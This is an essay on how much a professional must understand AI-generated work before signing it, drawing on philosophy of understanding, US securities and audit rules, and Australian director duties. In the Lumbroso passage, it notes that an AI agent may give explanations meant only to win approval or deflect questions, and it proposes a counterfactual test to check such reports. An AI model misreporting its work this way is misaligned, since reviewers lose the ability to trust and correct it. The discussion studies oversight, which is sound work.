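# What Counts as Genuine Understanding When a Professional Signs Off on AI Work

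## What a signature asserts and what it means to understand the work

Many professions require a named person to sign work before anyone else may rely on it. A finance chief signs a company's filings, an audit partner signs the opinion on its accounts, a doctor signs the clinical note and a licensed engineer seals the drawings for a bridge. The signer has rarely done all of the work and has often done very little of it. Signing off means approving the work and accepting responsibility for it, usually with a statement such as "I have reviewed this report". How much a signer must know about the work for that statement to be true was never quite settled, and the question matters more now that AI systems produce a growing share of signed work, often faster than anyone can read it.

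Nuclear licensing is a fairly clean example. The US Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into sections of the kind that companies file with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to get a licence. Gordian generated the 208-page document in a day, while a team typically needs four to six weeks. This was a proof of concept, not a real filing. It covered chapter 5 of an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). If a reactor company did file such a chapter, the applicant or an authorised officer would have to sign the application "under oath or affirmation", as federal rules in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) require for every licence application.

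At three minutes a page, that officer needs a little over ten hours to read the chapter, which is manageable. Getting questions answered is harder. If a team had spent a month on the chapter, the officer could ask people who remember why they treated one requirement as met and another as open. With Gordian, the engineers behind the original safety analysis can presumably still answer questions about its physics, but no person made the many small choices that turned the analysis into a licence chapter. The department says an expert evaluated the output for accuracy, gaps and consistency, and it praises the result, but it doesn't say how many errors there were or how the expert checked.

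Even before AI arrived, an officer's signature did not mean that the officer had read everything. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2025) puts recent major licensing efforts at hundreds of thousands of staff hours and millions of pages of documentation review. At the same three minutes each, one million pages would take one person about 25 working years to read.

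### Five things a signature can assert

A signature under the reactor chapter could make any of these claims, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. I received it. The document reached me and I let it go forward.
2. I followed a review procedure. I, or people working for me, carried out a set list of checks.
3. I have reasonable grounds to believe it is right. I hold evidence, about the work or about whoever produced it, that would persuade a sensible person.
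4. I can explain and defend it. Ask me why the chapter reaches a conclusion and I can tell you, and I can answer objections.
5. I could have produced it myself, given the time.

The ranking reflects how much the signer must personally know, but a stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. For example, a veteran reactor engineer may know enough to write a chapter she has never opened. A signer can honestly make all five claims about a document that contains a mistake, so none of them guarantees that the work is correct.

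They also call for different proof. An email log can establish receipt, and a completed checklist can establish procedure. But being able to explain the work or produce it is an ability, and no record of what the signer did can establish that. Somebody has to question the signer (a later section covers how). Organisations drift towards procedure partly because it is easy to document. The Department of Energy's next steps for the reactor project include a "reviewing agent" that will evaluate AI-generated documents against NRC guidance, and a rubric that will give Gordian's performance a confidence grade. An officer could run both without reading a page and still truthfully claim to have followed a procedure. Whether the officer would also have reasonable grounds depends on how often the agent and the rubric miss problems.

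Software developers ran into this ambiguity long before AI wrote much code. Maintainers of the Linux operating system attach labels to each proposed change to record who stands behind it. In a 2007 discussion on the Linux Kernel Mailing List, the developer Jeremy Fitzhardinge said that "Acked-by" generally meant having no objection to the idea, and that the person "may not have read beyond the changelog", the short description at the top. "Tested-by" meant that someone had run the change and nothing had broken. He gave that label more weight because it recorded something that had happened. Jonathan Corbet had drafted a formal statement of what "Reviewed-by" should commit a person to. Another developer on the list counted five labels in use and complained that people kept mixing them up, especially "Acked-by" and "Signed-off-by".

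Most professions have a single signature, whereas Linux had five labels. A person who signs "I have reviewed this report" could truthfully mean that they completed a checklist or that they spent a month arguing with the people who wrote it. The law partly settles what review a signature requires, but the duties differ for securities, audit, medicine and engineering. The next four sections cover them in turn.

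### What understanding consists of

To explain and defend a piece of work is to understand it. Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2015) gives the most useful philosophical account of understanding for this purpose, treating it as a set of abilities.

Suppose a report concludes that the cooling loop in a machine room is adequate. The machines give off 800 kilowatts of heat. Water runs through the loop at 10 kilograms a second, each kilogram absorbs 4.2 kilojoules for every degree it warms, and the water may warm by at most 20 degrees. The loop can therefore carry away 10 × 4.2 × 20 = 840 kilowatts, which is more than the 800 the machines give off.

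Someone who understands why the loop is adequate can follow a colleague's explanation of that sum and explain in their own words that enough water passes through to absorb the heat without getting too hot. They can conclude from the figures alone that the loop is adequate and, if given only that conclusion, pick out the facts that make it true and leave out irrelevant ones such as the make of the pump. Hills adds two abilities that concern slightly different cases. If the flow drops to 9 kilograms a second, the person can work out that capacity falls to 756 kilowatts and the loop is no longer adequate. If a technician reports that the same loop overheated in August, the person can suggest a possible reason, such as incoming water that was two degrees warmer, which would leave 18 degrees of permitted warming and also reduce capacity to 756 kilowatts.

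These last two abilities separate understanding from merely knowing the reason. An AI-written summary might tell the officer that the loop is adequate because its capacity exceeds the heat load. The officer then knows why, in a sense, and can repeat the reason at a hearing. But suppose the operator has added antifreeze, which lowers the coolant's specific heat from 4.2 to about 3.7. The officer can't tell from the summary whether this matters, but could if they understood the calculation, because they would see that capacity has fallen to 740 kilowatts and the loop is no longer adequate. So, for a signer, understanding the work means being able to explain the reasons for its conclusions and what would change if its inputs or assumptions changed.

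Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports considerable agreement that the abilities to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions make up understanding why something is so. Many philosophers conclude that understanding is a form of know-how, like riding a bicycle. Sullivan disagrees and holds that the same abilities are part of ordinary factual knowledge. Both sides would ask the signer the same questions, so their disagreement does not matter for signatures.

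Understanding the work also doesn't require being able to produce it. Many people can follow and defend a clever design, and say when it would fail, even though they would never have come up with it. So it is reasonable to ask a signer to understand work that an AI system did better or faster than the signer could.

### Verification and reliance

Verification means establishing that a result is correct, and it can be done without any understanding. A clerk who retypes the cooling sum into a calculator and gets 840 has verified the arithmetic. A technician who runs the machines at full load for a day and watches the thermometer has verified the conclusion, probably better than an engineer at a desk could, but may have no idea why it holds. Conversely, the engineer may understand the sum completely and never find out that the pump delivers 8 kilograms a second instead of 10.

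Scientists who write code with AI assistants seem to verify it far more than they try to understand it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8 per cent said they checked the code by running it and seeing no errors. This is weak even as verification, because wrong code often runs without errors. Only 19.4 per cent said they read the code, and 2.8 per cent asked the AI tool to explain it.

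Understanding a report is no substitute for verifying it. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several non-existent studies under the names of real researchers. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, found the same problem in PwC's Middle East reports, where one web address in the footnotes ended in "chatgpt.com". Whoever approved these reports may have been able to explain and defend every recommendation in them, but someone still needed to check the footnotes, which doesn't require understanding the subject.

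Reliance means accepting part of the work because one trusts the competence of someone or something else. The engineer who takes the flow of 10 kilograms a second from the pump maker's certificate has neither verified the figure nor understood how the maker got it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such reliance is often rational. He described a layperson who has not done the inquiry behind a belief and could not do it, who cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even be able to follow it. The layperson can still have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for the belief. Hardwig thought that someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

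Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched millions of photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. From an account by William Bugg, one of the participants, Hardwig concluded that many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own paper was produced. He offers two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without holding the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and each author may say only "we know". An affirmation that begins with "I" does not fit the second description well.

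According to Hardwig, a chain of people trusting other people is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A doctor, for example, may trust a cardiologist who has read trials run by investigators who saw the patients. It is not obvious that a chain ending in an AI system meets this condition. One answer is to treat the system as an instrument. People trust a thermometer because someone has tested it against known temperatures and so has evidence about thermometers of that kind. In the same way, a good record on similar documents could give the reactor officer reasonable grounds for trusting the system's work. But that record would not give the officer the reason for any particular passage, and it would count for less wherever the new document differed from the ones in the tests.

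Programmers appear to trust AI less than they trust colleagues when they review code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of people who review proposed code changes, 52.6 per cent said they would trust a human author's reasoning for complicated logic, while 15.0 per cent would trust AI output if it passed its tests. The two options were not quite parallel, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, but about half also said they scrutinised AI-written code more strictly.

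One objection to relying on Hardwig here is that he wrote mainly about laypeople, whereas signers sign because they are experts. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* defends thinking for oneself as the right ideal for people who serve as experts, even if it is a poor one for everyone else. This seems right up to a point, since the public gains nothing from an engineer's seal if the engineer has simply passed on what the software produced. But Hardwig had already pointed out that experts are constantly in the layperson's position within their own fields, and a signer who relied on nobody would sign very little. It seems sensible, then, to let signers rely on others for parts of the work, provided they know which parts, have grounds for relying on others for each, and do some thinking of their own about the rest.

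### Why approval does not require understanding

Most systems for overseeing AI ask a person to approve or reject what the machine has done. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy such a system. The approval step records only a yes or no, so approval from someone who spent a week on the document looks the same as approval from someone who never opened it. Lumbroso accepts that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval that the person would have given regardless of the content.

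Suppose one document in ten contains a serious error. If the signer approves everything, one approved document in ten is bad. If the signer instead stops four out of five of the bad documents and wrongly rejects one good one in twenty, about 2.3 per cent of approved documents are bad. The signature on any single approved document looks the same in both cases. Even the lower error rate would not prove that the signer understood the work, because a signer could match it by running a good set of automatic tests and obeying the result.

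Lumbroso's example of the problem comes from criminal courts in Virginia, where a risk assessment recommended some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to prison. The recommendation reached the judge as a ticked box on a cover sheet. Judges complied with the guidelines whether they followed it or imposed a custodial sentence within the normal range, and they did not have to give a written reason for either choice. Lumbroso cites an economic study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score. Because judges did not have to explain their choices, this disparity showed up only in statistics across many cases. Lumbroso concedes that a duty to give reasons might not have narrowed the gap, because people can justify almost anything afterwards.

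Software teams already approve AI agents' work, whether or not they have read all the code. Of the 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63 per cent required approval or warnings before an AI agent took a risky action. When reviewing the agents' code, 53 per cent focused on understanding the approach behind a change, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

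Explanations from the AI system help less than one might hope, because a system can produce an explanation that serves only to get the work approved. Lumbroso imagines an agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." A reviewer cannot tell from that sentence alone whether it is a true account or a way to head off questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, the reviewer can check. Lumbroso therefore proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition that would have reversed it. For the cooling loop, this would be a note that the design is adequate only while the flow stays above about 9.5 kilograms a second. Such a note puts in writing, in advance, something close to what Hills asks of a person who understands.

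An agent could invent such conditions too, so Lumbroso adds a test. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether the choice would change if some stated fact changed. The model that made the choice then does the task afresh, with and without the change, and the evaluator compares the result with the prediction. The test is still a proposal and has no results yet. It also examines only the record, so the officer who signs may still not have read it.

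Lumbroso's account of his own practice covers only one person and one project, but it gives a fair idea of what a careful signer can claim. He had AI systems build a whole mobile application in a programming language he did not know. He could test whether the app did what he wanted, and he could read and challenge the reasons the systems gave for their technical choices, but he would have needed someone else to verify those reasons. If he had signed for the app, he could have explained and defended its purpose and had reasonable grounds for believing that it worked, but he would have been relying on the AI systems for the code itself.

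## What officers, directors and underwriters must do before signing securities filings

US securities law expects the people who sign company filings to rely on others, since no chief financial officer (CFO) could trace every figure in a large company's accounts. How much they may rely on others depends on the filing. For a quarterly or annual report, the chief executive and the CFO each sign a personal certification. For a registration statement, which a company files to sell securities to the public, investors can sue a wider group, most of whom can avoid liability only by proving that they investigated properly.

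### The section 302 certification

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the personal certification. Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Certification of Principal Financial Officer*, which its CFO Evgeniy Ler signed for a quarterly report, is typical. Ler first certifies having reviewed the report. Ler then certifies, "based on my knowledge", that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing needed to keep it from being misleading, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows. A fact is material if a prudent investor ought to know it before buying.

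The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied the third statement to management's discussion of the results as well as the accounts in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the release that put section 302 into effect. The SEC also said that fair presentation is broader than compliance with accounting rules. Under the release, officers may not change the certification's wording, even trivially, so a CFO who understood everything except the pension note has no way to say so in the certification.

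The phrase "based on my knowledge" limits the second and third statements but not the first, so an officer who claims to have reviewed the report without doing so makes a false statement. If the officer reviewed it but missed an error, the other two statements may still be true, because they cover only what he or she knew. Taken alone, the qualifier would favour ignorance, because an officer who knows less is less likely to know something that contradicts the certification.

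The rest of the certification is meant to close that gap. The officers accept responsibility for "disclosure controls and procedures", the company's system for collecting the information it must disclose and getting it to management in time. They certify that they designed these controls so that material information would reach them, and that they have evaluated whether the controls work. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. An officer who claims not to have known about a problem therefore has to explain why the controls did not reveal it.

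Controls can deliver information to an officer without the officer understanding it, and the SEC did not prescribe any particular procedure. But when it estimated the rule's paperwork burden, it described certifying as "reading and thinking critically about" each report, and allowed each foreign company five hours for its annual report. At three minutes a page, one reader could cover 100 pages in that time, or two officers splitting the hours could cover 50 each. The estimate is not a legal standard, but it suggests that the SEC expected officers to read carefully rather than repeat the underlying work.

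Enforcement gives officers less reason to read than the wording does. A law firm's review of five years of SEC cases, Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), found the agency disinclined to pursue section 302 violations without some underlying fraud or significant accounting irregularity. The SEC has said that it could act over poor disclosure controls even where no disclosure was wrong, according to Mondaq. Still, an officer who signs an unread report that turns out to be accurate probably runs little risk. (A later section covers research on whether certification changed how officers behave.)

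### The reasonable-investigation defence

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or omission. They can sue everyone who signed it, every director, every underwriter (a bank that sells the securities to the public) and any expert who agreed to be named as the author of a part. Investors do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or that they read the document themselves.

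The company cannot escape liability by proving it was diligent. Anyone else can escape liability for an ordinary part of the document by proving that they investigated it reasonably, that the investigation gave them reasonable ground to believe it was true, and that they did believe it. The standard of reasonableness is what a prudent person would do in managing his own property. Someone who did not investigate cannot use ignorance as a defence.

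The Southern District of New York, a federal trial court, gave the fullest early account of this defence in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968). BarChris built bowling alleys and sold bonds to the public in May 1961. Its registration statement overstated its orders, hid loans its officers had made to the company and omitted how many customers had fallen behind on payments. The court assessed each defendant separately, and none of the signers established the defence for the ordinary parts of the document.

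Two of the directors, Vitolo and Pugliese, had founded the business and had little education. The court accepted that they would have found the document hard to read, if they read it at all, but held that a director who signed faced the same liability whether or not he had read or understood it. Auslander, a bank chairman who had just joined the board, was also liable. He had signed a loose signature page with no document attached, after two senior officers told him everything was in order. Kircher, the treasurer, had read and understood the prospectus, but he was still liable because he knew facts that made it false.

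In *BarChris*, Grant's position most resembles that of someone signing AI-written text. He was a director and the company's lawyer, and he drafted the document. The court believed he was honest. He had copied long passages from earlier prospectuses in what the court called "a scissors and paste-pot job", and statements that were accurate in January had become false by May. Grant asked the officers about changes and accepted their assurances. He never asked to see the contracts behind a reported $6.9 million of orders, about $4.5 million of which should not have been included. The court did not expect him to audit the company, but it did expect him to compare what people told him with the original records where that was easy to do.

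The underwriters did little better. Their lawyers asked sensible questions, got reassuring answers and sent a colleague to the company for one day, where he read minutes. The only "major contract" he could later remember seeing was an insurance policy. The court held that asking questions and accepting satisfactory answers was not an investigation, and that the lead bank was responsible for its lawyers' poor checking. By the same reasoning, a signer who asks a model whether the passage it drafted is accurate, and accepts a confident yes, has not investigated the passage. Having a second model compare the passage with contracts and ledgers might count for more, but the signer would presumably still be responsible if that check was inadequate.

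### Experts and red flags

The other signers need not investigate the parts of a filing that an expert has prepared or certified. They have to prove only that they did not believe those parts were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. Several *BarChris* defendants escaped liability for the 1960 accounts, which the accounting firm Peat, Marwick had audited, on this basis, although their defences failed for the rest of the filing. Kircher did not, because he had reason to believe that some of the audited figures were wrong.

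Cote (2004), in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, examined how far such reliance can go. WorldCom, a telephone company, had recorded part of its largest operating expense as long-term investment, which made the company look more profitable. The banks that underwrote its bonds in 2000 and 2001 asked Cote, the judge, to rule before trial that they could rely on WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen. She refused for two reasons.

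The first concerned quarterly figures. Andersen had audited the annual accounts but only reviewed the quarterly ones, a much smaller job, and had sent the banks "comfort letters" about them. Cote held that an accountant's opinion counts as an expert's part only if it is an audit opinion included in the registration statement with the accountant's consent. The banks therefore had to investigate the quarterly figures themselves. The comfort letters were important evidence of an investigation but not enough on their own.

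Her other reason was that even audited figures may call for investigation when there is a red flag, which she defined as any information that strips a signer of confidence in their accuracy. The investors pointed to WorldCom's line costs, roughly what it paid to carry traffic over other companies' networks. They calculated that these costs took a much smaller share of revenue at WorldCom than at AT&T or Sprint, its closest competitors. The banks replied that the gap was public and nobody had taken it for fraud. Cote answered that they still had a duty to apply their own expertise to the figures. She left a jury to decide whether the gap was a red flag, and did not find the banks liable. She also rejected one proposed red flag, the chief executive's heavy borrowing against his WorldCom shares, because the banks had no reason to think he would commit fraud to protect those shares.

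A cost ratio looks suspicious only to someone who knows what it measures and roughly what it should be. Section 11 therefore requires understanding indirectly. A signer who misses a warning that a prudent person would have caught is not excused for lacking the knowledge to recognise it.

The banks also argued that no investigation would have uncovered the fraud, since WorldCom's managers were hiding it from everyone. Cote held that a bank has a defence if it investigates reasonably and finds nothing, but not if it fails to investigate, even if it would have found nothing. In the terms of the opening section, section 11 requires the signer to have reasonable grounds and to have obtained them by a proper procedure, but not to be able to explain the document.

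### Whether AI-written text can be an expert's part

The wording of section 11 makes it very unlikely that AI-written text counts as an expert's part of a filing, which directors can sign without investigating unless something looks wrong. The experts whom investors can sue under the U.S. Code are accountants, engineers, appraisers and other people "whose profession gives authority" to what they say, and each must have agreed to be named. An expert who is sued must prove that he or she reasonably investigated his or her own part. An AI system is not a person in law, has no profession and cannot consent, and investors could not sue it.

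In *BarChris*, some defendants argued that the whole registration statement counted as an expert's part because lawyers had written it. The court called this an unreasonable reading of the statute. If a qualified lawyer's drafting does not turn ordinary text into an expert's part, a model's drafting should not either, however good the model is.

A human expert could still adopt AI-written text. Suppose an appraiser uses a model to draft a property valuation, checks it and consents to be named as its author. The valuation is then the appraiser's part of the filing, and the directors get the lighter test. But if they know that the appraiser sent the model's draft on without reading it, that is probably a red flag. A software company might offer to be named as the expert itself, but few are likely to try, because the company would have to persuade a court that its profession gave authority to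 the valuation and would be accepting liability to every investor who bought the securities.

### The Australian duty to understand

Australian law requires more of directors. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (Middleton, 2011) concerned the 2007 accounts of the Centro group, which owned shopping centres. One Centro company listed about A$1.5 billion of debt due within a year as long-term debt, and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion given after the balance date. Another misclassified about A$500 million. The directors approved the accounts after management had prepared them and the auditors had examined them.

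Middleton called the directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody suggested they were dishonest. He still held that they had breached their duty of care. They knew about the debts, or should have, and would have questioned the accounts if they had applied that knowledge while reading them. Directors may delegate bookkeeping and the preparation of accounts, but each must personally read and understand the financial statements before approving them, and ask about anything that looks inconsistent with what they know of the company.

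The directors' best argument was that Middleton was demanding more of directors than they do in practice. An auditor with over 40 years' experience testified that it would be "rare indeed" for non-executive directors to catch such a mistake. Middleton treated normal practice as relevant but not decisive. He also kept the duty fairly narrow. Directors do not need to know every accounting standard, and a mistake alone is not negligence. In this case they needed to know that debt due within 12 months generally counts as current, and that significant events after the balance date must be disclosed.

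The judge was less sympathetic to the directors' argument that the information about the borrowings got lost in a very large set of board papers. He answered, in a passage quoted in Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?*, that a board can control the information it receives and can take more time if there is a lot of it. Boards whose AI tools produce longer papers every quarter would find it hard to argue that their position is different.

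### Demanding understanding and refusing to excuse its absence

Directors who did not understand the document lost in both *BarChris* and *Healey*, but on different grounds. Under section 11, the law applied in *BarChris*, a director is liable if the filing was false and he or she cannot prove a proper investigation, leaving aside any expert's part. Under the Australian duty applied in *Healey*, failing to read and understand the accounts is itself the breach.

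| What happened | Section 11 | Duty in *Healey* |
|---|---|---|
| The document is accurate, and the director never read it | Not liable | Probably in breach |
| The document is false, and the director neither read it nor investigated | Liable | In breach |
| The document is false, and the director understood it but checked nothing | Liable | Depends on whether the director's own knowledge should have exposed the error |
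| The document is false, and the director understood it, investigated reasonably and found nothing | Not liable | Probably not in breach |

The first row matters most for AI. If a drafting system improves so that one filing in 200 contains a material error instead of one in 20, a director who signs without reading is ten times less likely to face a section 11 claim and has that much less reason to read. The duty in *Healey* stays the same however accurate the system becomes. If the only aim of reading is accurate filings, section 11 sensibly lets signers put their effort into whichever checks find the most errors. But if investors also need a director who can answer questions when something goes wrong, only the Australian rule requires one.

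The stricter duty did not bring heavier penalties in this case. The Centro chief executive paid A$30,000 plus a share of costs, and the CFO received a two-year ban from managing companies, according to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*. The non-executive directors faced only formal declarations and costs. Citigroup, by contrast, paid about $2.6 billion to settle the WorldCom investors' claims against it, which included fraud as well as section 11. A director comparing those outcomes might well prepare more carefully for the American rule.

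### Certifying commentary that a model wrote

Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) requires a registered principal, meaning a licensed supervisor, at a US brokerage firm to approve most communications to retail investors before the firm uses them. FINRA reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, so a principal who approves an AI-drafted brochure has the same duty as one who approves a colleague's. The principal's licence, which requires passing an examination on the rules, doesn't show that he or she understood the brochure.

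AI is also moving into the reports that CFOs certify. In the column *When AI Writes the Number*, finance consultant Sampath (2026) argues that officers used to rely on a chain of people who could each explain their judgement, and that a model leaves a gap in that chain. Sampath says the officer needs a "reasonable basis" for the certification. That phrase is closer to section 11, because section 302 refers only to the officer's knowledge, but the statements about controls arguably require much the same thing. According to Sampath, larger companies are settling on letting AI draft analysis while a person signs off anything that reaches an external report. Sampath also reports public remarks by the US audit regulator that AI should support professional judgement rather than replace it, with clear records of how people reviewed the output.

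Suppose a company's quarterly revenue is $200 million, the same as a year earlier, but its gross profit has fallen from $80 million to $74 million. A model writes the variance commentary, which explains why figures have changed, and attributes the fall to higher freight costs. The previous two reports gave the same explanation. Freight costs did rise, from $10 million to $11.5 million, but the other $4.5 million of the fall came from writing down unsold stock of a new product. Every figure in the report is correct, but an investor would conclude that the company's problem is shipping rather than a new product that isn't selling.

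The CFO reads the report, so she can truthfully certify that she reviewed it. The next two statements cover only what she knows, so they may be true if nobody told her about the write-down. But CFOs usually hear about write-downs of that size. If she approved this one a month ago, she is in much the same position as Kircher, who knew the facts that made his prospectus false.

The controls may not help her. If a reviewer only checks that each figure in the commentary matches the ledger, the passage will pass, because freight did rise by $1.5 million. Sampath describes a similar failure at a client, where payments satisfied every approval rule in the system although the data behind them was wrong. A better control would require the model to put an amount on every cause and would reject any explanation whose amounts did not add up to the whole change. Freight accounts for $1.5 million of a $6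 million fall, so this control would send the draft back with $4.5 million unexplained. Someone who manages the stock could then confirm the real reason from the records.

The CFO could also catch the error herself by calculating what gross profit would have been if freight had not risen. It would have been $75.5 million, still well below last year's $80 million, so freight cannot be the main reason. This check takes a minute and is close to the opening section's definition of understanding, because it shows she can see what would change if one input were different.

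A court might still decide that the misleading explanation was not material. In *BarChris*, the judge thought investors in a fast-growing, speculative company would not have cared that earnings were about 65 cents a share rather than the 75 cents reported. But the CFO would be unwise to count on that, partly because she may not know which legal test will apply. Cote explains that large companies can register securities in advance and sell them later, and that their registration statements incorporate the quarterly reports they file in the meantime. If the company sells bonds that way next month, the freight explanation becomes part of a registration statement. Neither a model nor an auditor's quarterly review can make it an expert's part of that statement. If the CFO signed the statement and investors sue, she will have to prove that she investigated the explanation, not just that she read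 it and knew of nothing wrong.

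## What the audit partner must know before signing the opinion

Directors and underwriters can usually rely on the auditor's opinion of a company's annual accounts, but the partner in charge of the audit relies on other people too. In the audit of a large company, junior staff test transactions, other offices audit foreign subsidiaries, and specialists value property and pensions. The partner may do none of this work personally.

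In the US, the firm signs the audit report and names the partner in a separate public form. In the UK, the partner signs in their own name. In both countries, the partner has to decide whether the audit supports the opinion.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to write standards for auditors of US public companies, inspect their work and discipline them. Before then, auditors relied more on their own good character. In an April 2026 speech, *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, PCAOB board member George Botic recalled a 1933 Senate hearing at which the accountant Arthur Carter answered "our conscience" when a senator asked him who would audit the auditors.

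### What the opinion asserts

Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's standard on auditors' general responsibilities, an auditor should give a clean opinion only after following the PCAOB's standards and obtaining enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are fair in all material respects. In the opening section's terms, the opinion asserts that the auditor followed a procedure and has reasonable grounds. The evidence must provide "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of assurance but not certainty, so an auditor can properly give a clean opinion on accounts that turn out to be wrong.

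The partner must also determine that the significant judgements behind the opinion are appropriate and that the evidence supports them. Suppose a struggling customer owes the company $50 million and management expects to recover $45 million. The partner needs to know why the team accepted that figure, and should be able to say how it would change if the customer lost its largest contract. This is close to being able to explain and defend the work, but it applies only to the most important judgements, not to every invoice the team tested.

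An earlier standard explicitly required the partner to know the relevant accounting and auditing standards and be knowledgeable about the client, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024). AS 1000 replaced that standard with a general requirement of competence and a list of what the partner must evaluate or determine. The change probably makes little practical difference, since a partner who knew nothing about the client could hardly judge whether the team's decisions were appropriate.

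ISA 220 (Revised), the international equivalent for the partner's role, requires the partner to be involved enough throughout the audit to have a basis for assessing the team's significant judgements and conclusions. Its guidance lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, among the threats to an auditor's scepticism. AS 1000 addresses this risk more generally by requiring auditors to consider their own potential bias as well as management's.

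### What the partner must review personally

Partners can get help supervising the team, but this does not reduce their responsibility. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that the audit went as planned, that the team dealt properly with significant issues and that the evidence supports the opinion. The partner must finish this review before the firm releases its report.

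The supervision a piece of work gets depends on the risk of a material error, the complexity of the company and the ability of the person doing the work. In practice the partner reads a small part of the file, including the document where the team collects its significant findings, and so depends on other people to recognise what is significant. Team members have a professional duty to raise concerns about important accounting issues, however those concerns arose. A junior checking invoice prices who notices that three suppliers share an address should tell someone. An AI agent has no such duty, so the team has to decide what the agent should report and check that it does.

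A second senior auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, also examines the significant judgements before the report is issued. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* bars anyone who led either of the company's previous two audits from serving as the reviewer. To stay objective, the reviewer should not make decisions for the team, and the partner remains responsible for the audit. A check by a second AI model probably does not reduce what the partner must know if a human expert's review does not.

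### The experienced-auditor test

The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard on audit documentation, contains the closest thing to a test of understanding in these rules. The file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, when and how extensively, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. This reader must also be able to tell who performed and reviewed the work, and when. An experienced auditor understands auditing reasonably well and has studied the company's industry and the accounting issues relevant to it. The PCAOB drew on a similar test that the US General Accounting Office had written for government audits.

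The test is whether an outsider can understand the audit from the file, so it doesn't measure the partner's own understanding. A partner can pass with very little understanding if the staff have written a clear file, or fail despite understanding everything. Suppose an inspector finds no record that the team counted $20 million of stock in a warehouse, and the partner gives a detailed and convincing account of the day they counted it. Once the deadline for completing the file has passed, that account is not enough, because a spoken explanation can clarify other written evidence but cannot replace it.

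Testing the file makes sense because the firm must keep it for seven years. By the time of an inspection or a lawsuit, the partner may have retired or forgotten the details, or may have an interest in remembering them favourably. Next year's team also needs the file.

A clear audit file used to be some evidence that the people who wrote it understood the audit, because it is hard to write clearly about work you don't understand. A language model can now turn a folder of spreadsheets into a clear memo that nobody on the team could defend. An outsider may understand the audit from that memo without learning whether the partner does.

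### Relying on specialists and on software

Auditors regularly use work they could not do themselves, such as an appraiser's valuation of a shopping centre. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers specialists the audit firm hires from outside. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that separate rules cover specialists on the firm's own staff and those who work for the company being audited.

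Before using an outside appraiser, the auditor should assess her qualifications, experience and reputation, and ask whether she has ties to the company. They should agree on who will test the data, the assumptions and the methods. The auditor then reads her report and checks whether it fits the other evidence. If she assumes a shopping centre is full but the rent records show a third of the shops are empty, the auditor has to do more work or ask her to. The auditor needs grounds for trusting the appraiser and enough knowledge of the company to notice when her answer doesn't fit, but doesn't need to be able to value the shopping centre.

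An AI tool almost certainly does not count as a specialist. The PCAOB defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing, and it treats information technology as part of those fields. Any test the tool runs on the accounts is therefore the audit team's own work, and the partner has to supervise it like the rest.

The questions about specialists are still useful. An agent has no professional licence, but the firm can find out how well it performed on accounts with known errors. The question about ties to the company also applies, though less obviously. If the company's bookkeeping software and the auditor's agent use the same underlying model, both may miss the same mistake.

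The PCAOB has also amended its standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and on responding to risks (AS 2301) to cover "technology-assisted analysis", roughly the use of software to analyse electronic data. According to CalCPA, the professional society for California's accountants, auditors must now evaluate whether the information they obtain or process with such tools is relevant and reliable. They must also investigate the items an analysis picks out to see whether these, individually or together, point to errors or weak controls. The amendments do not specifically address AI.

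The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) comes closer to requiring understanding. Under changes to its ethics code that took effect in December 2024, accountants who intend to use a technology's output must determine whether it is appropriate for their purpose. Relevant factors include whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, and whether the accountant can understand and explain it or has access to an expert who can. A partner who does not understand the tool could satisfy that last factor only by having access to an expert who does.

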